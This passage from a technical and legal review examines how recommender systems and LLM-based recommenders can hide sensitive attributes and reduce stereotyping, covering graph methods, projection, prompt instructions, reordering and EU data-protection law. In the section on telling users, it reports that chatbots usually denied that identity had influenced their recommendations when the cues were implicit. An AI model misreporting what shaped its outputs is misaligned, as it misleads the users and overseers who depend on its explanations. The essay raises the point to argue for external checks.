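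Fairwalk would preserve a link that exists within each gender. If A's male and female followers were each twice as likely as others of their gender to follow an account about the same sport, that ratio would stay the same. The method therefore comes close to separating evidence about the person from evidence about the group. But each of the 20 women now counts nine times as much as each man, so the result depends heavily on the habits of a few people.

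*CrossWalk* (2021) adjusts the steps more finely, giving more weight to links between groups and to links near the boundary. Accuracy tests can make both methods look worse than they are, because they usually count a predicted link as correct only if it already exists. Political blogs, for example, mostly link to their own side, so any method that predicts more links across the divide will score lower, even if readers would have welcomed those links.

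### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which tries to predict the sensitive attribute from each vector. The main program learns vectors that minimise

L = L_task − λ L_adversary

L_task is the program's error on its ordinary task, such as predicting follows, and L_adversary is the adversary's error. A higher adversary error improves the program's score, and λ sets by how much. Bose and Hamilton applied this idea to graph embeddings in 2019, using a separate filter for each attribute so that a system could hide several at once. In 2022 Ganhör and colleagues used adversarial training to hide users' gender in film and music recommenders.

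An adversary's failure to recover an attribute doesn't mean the attribute has been removed. Ravfogel and colleagues cite an experiment by Elazar and Goldberg in which the attribute seemed well hidden, but newly trained classifiers of the same design as the adversary could often recover it.

Ahire and colleagues tested adversarial training on data from the Slovak social network Pokec. They trained an ordinary graph model and FairGNN, which uses an adversary to hide users' region, to predict whether users worked in a certain field. FairGNN was no less accurate than the ordinary model (67.8% compared with 67.0%), but it barely reduced the gap between regions in the share of positive predictions, from 69 to 68 percentage points.

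FairGNN's vectors were also more segregated by region than the ordinary model's. When the researchers linked each user to the users with the most similar vectors, 83% of the links were within a region, compared with 56% for the ordinary model and about 55% expected from random links. Ahire and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of regions to hide them.

I would not put much weight on that explanation. Predictions that differ by 69 points between regions are hard to reconcile with vectors that mix the regions almost at random. The researchers found no significant differences, but they trained each model only three times, and with three pairs of results their test can't give a p-value below 0.25, however large the difference.

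### Correcting the predicted links

A third approach leaves the vectors alone and changes the predictions. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, start with P, a table of the predicted probability of a link between every two users, and look for a table of corrections U that minimises

NF(P + U) + α ‖U‖

The first term is the gap between groups. If the average predicted chance of linking to a woman is 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men, the gap is 0.2. The second term is the size of the corrections, and a higher α keeps the result closer to the original predictions. The researchers apply this separately to users at each distance in the network, because a method that only counts links between groups can succeed by adding those links where the groups already mix.

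Corrections between users who were already linked didn't reduce accuracy, but only because the test didn't include those pairs. Accuracy could fall substantially among friends of friends, where many of the missing links are and where most "people you may know" suggestions come from.

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, compared four methods on six networks. FairAdj constrains the model to predict links within and between groups at similar rates. DetConstSort and MORAL reorder a finished list of predicted links. MORAL uses a separate model for each type of pair, such as two women or a woman and a man, and combines their predictions so that the list has the same mix of pairs as the existing network. These are the results for Facebook friendships, with gender as the attribute, and for Twitter links between basketball players, with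 nationality as the attribute:

| Method | Facebook, precision | Facebook, exposure gap | Basketball, precision | Basketball, exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| FairAdj | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| DetConstSort | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| MORAL | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Precision is the share of the top 1,000 predicted links that exist. The exposure gap measures how much the mix of pairs on the list differs from the mix in the network, giving more weight to pairs near the top. The ideal gap is 0.

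Reordering gives the best results, but MORAL and DetConstSort also start from the same predictions, which are probably better than FairAdj's, so FairAdj's constraint does not explain the whole difference between 0.75 and 0.52. On the two large Pokec networks, every method that could run scored 1.00, presumably because any model can find the 1,000 easiest links. FairAdj ran out of memory on those two networks and on one other.

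Comparisons in this field need checking. In the paper that introduced MORAL, DetConstSort had a precision of 0.07 or less on four of the six networks. Oldenburg and colleagues repeated the test and got a precision of at least 0.97 on all four. They also found that MORAL's published code calculated the target mix incorrectly.

MORAL's stated aim is to avoid amplifying the network's existing imbalances. If women rarely link to women in the existing network, a list with a perfect score contains just as few such links.

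### When tastes really differ

All of these methods can harm the people they should help if groups want different things. In the film service used earlier to compare measures, 70 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men like romance films. Suppose each user's vector has two numbers, one for liking romance (1 or 0) and one for being a woman (1 or 0). LEACE sets the second number to 0.5 for everyone and changes the first as follows:

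| Users | Romance score before | Romance score after |
|---|---|---|
| 70 women who like romance | 1 | 0.8 |
| 30 men who like romance | 1 | 1.2 |
| 30 women who don't | 0 | −0.2 |
| 70 men who don't | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average woman | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average man | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The averages now match, as LEACE guarantees. But a woman who loves romance scores 0.8, while a man who loves it equally scores 1.2, purely because of their gender. Anyone who knows which users love romance can therefore infer their gender from their scores.

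*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method of this kind can avoid the problem. If an attribute and a task are statistically associated, equalising the groups' averages both overall and among people with the same task label destroys the linear signal for the task. In the example, making the overall averages equal while also treating all romance fans alike requires deleting the romance score.

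He and colleagues propose to equalise the averages only among people with the same task label. In the film service, this would remove the second number and leave the romance score alone. Women would still receive more romance films than men, but only because more of them like romance. This criterion fits the definition of stereotyping better than overall equality does. They tested the method on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, where it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. Applying it to a music or film service would be harder, because it requires each person's real taste in thousands of items, which is what the service is meant to predict.

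Ravfogel and colleagues measured how the loss of accuracy from projection grows as the sensitive attribute becomes more closely associated with the one being predicted. They trained a program to tell happy tweets from sad ones, using tweets in African American English and Standard American English. When the happy tweets and the sad tweets were each split evenly between the dialects, projection reduced accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of the original 84% came from using dialect as a shortcut, which projection was meant to prevent. But 67% is well below the 75% that the program achieved after projection when dialect and mood were unrelated, so projection must have removed information about mood too.

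Erasing several attributes separately can miss their combinations, just as measuring them separately can. If young women and older men are at 1 on some scale, older women and young men are at 0, and all four groups are the same size, then women and men have the same average, as do young and older people, so LEACE would change nothing. Treating every combination as its own group solves this, but the number of groups grows quickly. MORAL needs a model for each pairing of groups, including each group with itself, so ten age groups alone require 55 models.

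### Inferred politics under European law

Most of these experiments try to remove gender, but gender and age are not among the specially protected categories in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 9, which restricts data "revealing" political opinions, also covers ethnic origin, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list similar rules in Brazil, South Korea and Switzerland.

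The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly. A 2022 case (C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online. The court ruled that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner counts as processing sensitive data, because the name can indicate the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), it applied Article 9 to records of visits to websites related to the protected categories. It added that the prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

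X therefore could not defend itself simply by saying it never meant to learn anyone's politics. It might instead rely on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", since follow lists on X are visible to others, but the court has read that exception narrowly. In 2024 it ruled that Max Schrems's public statement about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising (C-446/21).

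Neither ruling on indirect inference settles whether a vector reveals political opinions. Anyone can understand the name of a spouse or a website, but inferring politics from the 256 numbers in one of X's vectors requires first finding the political direction, which takes political information about other users. One could argue that the vector is therefore no more revealing than any other record of behaviour. If every record from which a program could guess someone's politics were sensitive, Article 9 would cover follow lists, playlists and perhaps restaurant visits.

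I think the better argument is that the recommender already uses the political information, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Courts would still have to decide how accurate an inference must be. A correlation of 0.887 with left–right position is much more informative than the fact that someone follows Chick-fil-A, which leaves the odds that they are a Republican near even.

Such a vector more clearly amounts to profiling, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their preferences and interests. A vector that predicts what someone will like fits that description even without a political direction. The dispute is over whether the profiling uses sensitive data, which matters because the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting advertisements using profiles based on such data. The act also requires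 the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, so their users can avoid the problem without any projection.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. Developers who found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop them from affecting the system's output. Projection might help a developer meet the second condition, though a court might not be satisfied if a small neural network could still recover users' politics.

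A company also needs political labels to find the direction it wants to remove, and collecting them itself involves processing sensitive data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows companies to use such data to correct bias, but only in systems it classes as high-risk, which do not normally include social media feeds. The European Commission's 2025 proposals would extend this permission to other AI systems.

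A company could find the direction using labels from consenting volunteers and then remove it from every user's vector, because projection needs no labels once the direction is known. But it would need many volunteers. With 256 numbers per vector and 682 people, as many as took part in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, a direction fitted to random labels would still correlate with them at about 0.6. With 8,249 people, the number for whom they had political scores, the correlation would still be about 0.18.

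## Reducing stereotyping in language-model recommendations

Projection requires access to a system's vectors. A company that uses someone else's language model sees only the text it returns, so the easiest remedy to try is adding a sentence to the prompt that asks the model to be fair. Other remedies change the model itself, reorder the finished list of recommendations or give users more control over it.

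### Asking the model to be fair

Rotar and colleagues tried three instructions meant to reduce bias on small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They tested job and news recommendations where a pronoun or a role hints at the user's gender or age. The first instruction tells the model that it is an unbiased recommender. The second asks it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group. The third also names the attribute, gender or age.

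The table shows the job results for 300 people. Each figure is the range of exact overlap with the neutral list, so 0 means that every pronoun or role changed the list by the same amount.

| Model and cue | No instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Name the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, pronouns | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Llama, pronouns | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
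| Mistral, pronouns | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Gemma, age roles | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Llama, age roles | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Mistral, age roles | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

The instructions reduced the range in eight of the nine comparisons for age, but increased it in seven of the nine for gender. With Gemma, the range for pronouns roughly tripled under every instruction. Pronouns had little effect without the instructions, and an instruction about discrimination may make gender more prominent in the prompt.

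The paper's headline improvement of 74% is its best case, in which the second instruction reduced the spread across Llama's age roles from 0.208 to 0.054. Accuracy fell in this case, although Rotar and colleagues describe it as comparable. Across the age roles, Llama's average score for matching the jobs people went on to choose was 0.41 without an instruction and either 0.37 or 0.29 with the second instruction, because the paper's text and table imply different column orders.

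In the news test, the fairness instruction that named gender caused an over-correction. With this instruction, the models recommended many more stories about women's achievements and women's sport when the prompt referred to the user as "her", while the lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. The reading histories were the same throughout, so the instruction had introduced a new stereotype about what women want to read.

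Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2025), in *FACTER*, replaced the general instruction with examples of the model's own mistakes. Their program gives each recommendation a score:

S = d + λΔ

Here d is the distance from the recommendation to an item the user is known to like, and Δ is the largest distance from the recommendation to those for people with similar histories but a different gender or age. The weight λ was 0.7. If S exceeds a threshold, the program counts a violation and adds the case to the prompt as something to avoid.

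After three rounds on film ratings from MovieLens, violations fell from 112 to 5, while accuracy fell slightly, from 0.458 to 0.445 on a standard ranking measure. But a separate measure of how much recommendations changed when the user's attributes changed fell by only 20%. The violation count is a weaker measure because its score includes d, so a recommendation that is merely inaccurate can count as unfair.

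Fayyazi and colleagues say that the threshold tightens after each violation, but the formula in their main text never changes it. The version in their appendix raises it, which would make later violations less likely even if the recommendations stayed the same.

### Hiding attributes inside the model

In *UP5*, Hua, Ge and colleagues (2023) were among the first to change a language-model recommender itself. They worked with P5, a small model trained to recommend items by their ID numbers. When asked for a user's gender, P5 did no better than chance, but a classifier trained on its internal vectors predicted gender with an AUC of 0.75.

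Hua and colleagues kept P5's weights fixed and trained a prefix, a short series of vectors placed before each request. They trained it against an adversarial classifier that predicted the user's gender. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.54. P5 ranked the user's next film first in 26.8% of cases, down from 30.3%. Hiding age or occupation instead of gender slightly increased that share.

A prefix of five vectors adds less than 0.1% to the size of the model, so a service could store one prefix for each attribute and let users choose which attributes to hide. Another module combines the prefixes for users who want to hide several.

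Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, avoid the adversary by using repeated projection. Ordinary projection misses non-linear patterns, such as men's vectors at 2 and −2 and women's at 0.5 and −0.5. To expose these patterns, the program first adds a little noise to the vector h that summarises a prompt, then calculates 4,096 extra numbers from it:

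φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Ωh + b)

D is the number of extra features, and Ω and b contain random numbers. The program attaches φ(h) to h, trains linear probes on the longer vector and stacks their weights in a table W. It then builds the projection that removes everything those probes use:

P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

The rest of the model takes a vector of the original length, so the program keeps only P₁₁, the block of P that acts on the original numbers, and replaces h with P₁₁h.

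In the example, suppose the only extra feature is cos(h). It is −0.42 for both men and 0.88 for both women, so a linear probe can now separate the men from the women. The projection erases this feature, but the last step discards it anyway, and the original numbers are still 2, −2, 0.5 and −0.5. The procedure therefore detects the non-linear signal but leaves it in the vector that the model uses.

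Keeping one block can also remove less of a linear signal. If a probe's weights are 0.6 for the original number and 0.8 for the extra one, P₁₁ multiplies the original by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, whereas projecting the original number alone would set it to 0.

The measured results are still good. A small neural network trained to find gender in the vectors had an AUC about 22 points from chance before the treatment and 1 point afterwards. The kernel step doesn't explain this well, so most of the signal may have been linear, or the later training may have removed the rest.

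When Cui and colleagues removed gender, the share of cases in which the model ranked the user's next film first fell from 58.0% to 39.7%. When they removed gender, age and occupation together, the share was 56.1%. They attribute the recovery to adapters, small trainable additions to the model. One set of gates controls how strongly the program removes each attribute, and another controls how much useful information the adapters put back. The adapters were designed for several attributes at once, which may explain why removing three reduced accuracy less than removing one.

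Cui and colleagues also report much better accuracy on films than UP5, but their model has a billion parameters, about nine times as many as P5. Most of the difference existed before either team hid anything.

### Removing the effect of a cue

Both methods start from recorded attributes such as gender. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, start from the implicit cues in a conversation. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user mentioned things associated with a group, and ended each with the same request for five films. Subtracting the model's activations in the neutral conversation from those in the other gives the effect of the cues:

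ΔA = A(with cues) − A(neutral)

Across five open models, cues associated with Black users and with children always changed the recommendations, while cues associated with White users never changed them significantly. For Black users and children, ΔA correlated positively with the share of films that GPT-4o classified as typical of the group, with coefficients between 0.48 and 0.85.

Yan and colleagues then averaged ΔA over many conversations and projected that direction out while three of the models generated answers. This reduced the effect of the cues at least as much as telling the models to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. The models' general abilities stayed largely intact.

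Removing one cue's effect while keeping another's worked only for some models and attributes. Steering the model towards an identity the user has stated, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did, is therefore a better fit for someone who wants a chatbot to consider their culture but not their age.

### Training against exaggeration

Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Mitigating Stereotype-aware Unfairness in LLM-based Recommendations*, chose a goal closer to the definition of stereotyping used here. They allow women and men to get different films, but require that typically female films make up no larger a share of a woman's recommendations than of her own history.

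They call a film typical of women if the share of women who have watched it is unusually far above the share of men. For each group, the score is

SF = 1 − (share of typical items in users' histories) / (share among their recommendations)

If typical films make up 20% of women's histories and 80% of their recommendations, SF is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A score of 0 means no exaggeration. The score doesn't account for which films the model could choose from, so a skewed set of candidates can raise it too.

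Training on people's film ratings raised the language model T5's stereotyping score on MovieLens from 0.60 to 0.75. Typical films were about 2.5 times as common in the recommendations as in the histories before this training, and about 4 times as common afterwards. The training also made the recommendations more accurate.

During training, the method inserts group labels such as "female" into copies of the prompt. A router assigns the copies to four small modules, which learn to produce extra vectors for the model's input. The method then combines these vectors using learned weights. Training minimises the recommendation error plus the size of SF.

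This reduced SF on films from 0.75 to 0.55, but the share of liked films that the model found also fell, from 70% to 51%. On a dataset of books, where the groups were teenagers and adults, SF fell only from 0.59 to 0.56, while the share of liked books found rose from 64% to 73%. A version that chose its modules at random had by far the lowest SF on books, 0.31, but its recommendations were barely better than guesses.

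Zhao and colleagues also measured the model's accuracy separately for films typical of the user's own gender and for other films. Before the remedy, its AUC for predicting whether a user would like a film was 0.72 for the gender-typical films and 0.47 for the others, slightly worse than guessing. Average accuracy hides this gap, which affects people whose tastes are not typical of their gender.

### Reordering the finished list

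A company can also correct a list after the model has written it, even if the model is closed. Gan and Dong tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) on GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3-8B, using film and music data.

Each model first received a user's history, then one added true sentence about the user's gender, age or both. Three rewordings of the request that did not mention identity served as a control. The identity sentence changed the recommendations more than rewording did, and on average moved them towards items especially popular with the user's group. This happened with all three models on both datasets.

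Their program then reorders the list by combining the model's ranking with a penalty for items popular in the group. In simplified form, an item's new score is

score = α r + (1 − α)(1 − φ)

where r is high for items the model ranked near the top and φ is the item's popularity in the group, from 0 to 1. The weight α is lower for users whose history is unusual for their group, so the program changes their lists more. Here is an invented example for two women who received the same list:

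| Film | r | φ among women | New score, unusual history (α = 0.5) | New score, typical history (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Space documentary | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Romantic comedy | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Thriller | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The woman with unusual tastes now gets the documentary first and the thriller second. The other woman's list stays in its original order.

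Reordering reduced the average movement towards the group's favourites by 62%. More users found something they liked in their top 20, although a measure that gives more weight to liked items near the top fell slightly. Gan and Dong also report gains on a new measure that gives more weight to liked items that are less popular in the group, but their program promotes those items.

As a side effect, the penalty also moves down films that everybody loves, because it depends on how popular an item is with women, not on how much more popular it is with women than with everyone else. The program must also know the user's gender to apply the penalty.

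Reordering posts can help authors as well as readers. In the earlier example of five posts by men above five by women, the women received 35% of the exposure. Alternating the posts, with a man's first, raises this to 45% without removing any. But the platform would need to know or guess the authors' gender, and would sometimes rank a less relevant post above a more relevant one.

### Telling users, and asking them

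Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. They did not test this proposal, and their results show that a chatbot's own report is not enough to tell whether identity had an influence, because the models usually denied it when the identity cues were implicit.

The service itself could give a more reliable notice by rerunning the request without the cue and reporting any change larger than rewording alone produces. This would at least double the computation, and it would be difficult when the cue is a dialect or a long history that the service can't simply delete.

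*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a user study in which 19 participants asked a chatbot for help with a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window, a version that displayed the model's guesses about their demographics, and a version that also let them change the guesses and regenerate the answers. The researchers could compare the guesses with what participants said about themselves. Seventeen of the participants were under 35, and a study of this size is better suited to testing whether people understand such controls than whether recommendations improve.

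Changing a guessed gender from "male" to "female" may just replace one stereotype with another. An editable list of interests, such as space documentaries and crime novels, would let users correct the evidence themselves. But more personal detail does not guarantee equal treatment. *PerFairX* (2025) reports that adding personality information to prompts for ChatGPT and DeepSeek made film and music recommendations fit individuals better, but could widen differences between demographic groups.

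If a chatbot asks before using an attribute it has guessed, the question can reveal the guess. A user who has never mentioned race may not welcome being asked whether the chatbot should consider it. The chatbot could instead ask every applicant whether the make-up of a university's student body matters to them. Each answer would be evidence about that applicant, and the chatbot would not need to guess anyone's race.

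### Hidden attributes and wanted ones

The main objection to hiding attributes is that their proxies remain, and Zhao and colleagues' results support it. T5 scored 0.79 on SF when the prompt stated the user's gender, 0.75 when it did not, and 0.72 when it stated the opposite gender. The film titles in the user's history were enough to produce nearly all of the measured exaggeration. Pagan and colleagues found large skews for authors even when the models were given only the text of posts.

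Deleting the label is still worthwhile where the label has no legitimate use, because doing so has little downside. But a company that does only this can expect just a small improvement. It would do better to reduce the exaggeration, which it can measure by comparing recommendations with each person's history.

The opposite objection is that some people want their identity considered. A Black student who asks for universities where they would feel at home may want historically Black universities on the list, and an instruction to ignore race could remove them. The reordering program could likewise work against a woman who has just asked for films popular with other women. A sensible rule would be to use an attribute when the user gives it as a reason, and to require more evidence when the model has only guessed it. UP5's separate prefixes make such choices technically possible, but Hua and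 colleagues tested them on stored ratings, without asking users what they wanted to hide.

### Old film ratings and small models

Five of these remedies were tested on MovieLens, whose widely used smaller datasets contain ratings from around 2000 or earlier. The version that Zhao and colleagues used has 943 users and records gender as male or female. Language models contain a lot of information about famous films, so a correction that works on MovieLens might work less well for job adverts or little-known musicians. None of the experiments used a list of followed accounts.

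Most of the models are also small or old. Zhao and colleagues used T5, Cui and colleagues used a version of Llama with a billion parameters, and Fayyazi and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion. The exception is Gan and Dong, who tested two recent commercial models, but only on reordering.

A remedy may also work for one kind of demographic cue and fail for another. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and finds that the choice of cue can change the conclusion about bias. An instruction that works when the prompt says "a senior citizen" therefore needs a separate test on prompts where only the writing style suggests the user's age.

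Ma and colleagues add that most studies use English and examine a single set of recommendations. In a real conversation, users react to the first list, and their replies become part of the next prompt. If a woman is offered five romances and picks the one she dislikes least, her choice adds evidence to the prompt that she likes romance, and no instruction about gender will remove it.
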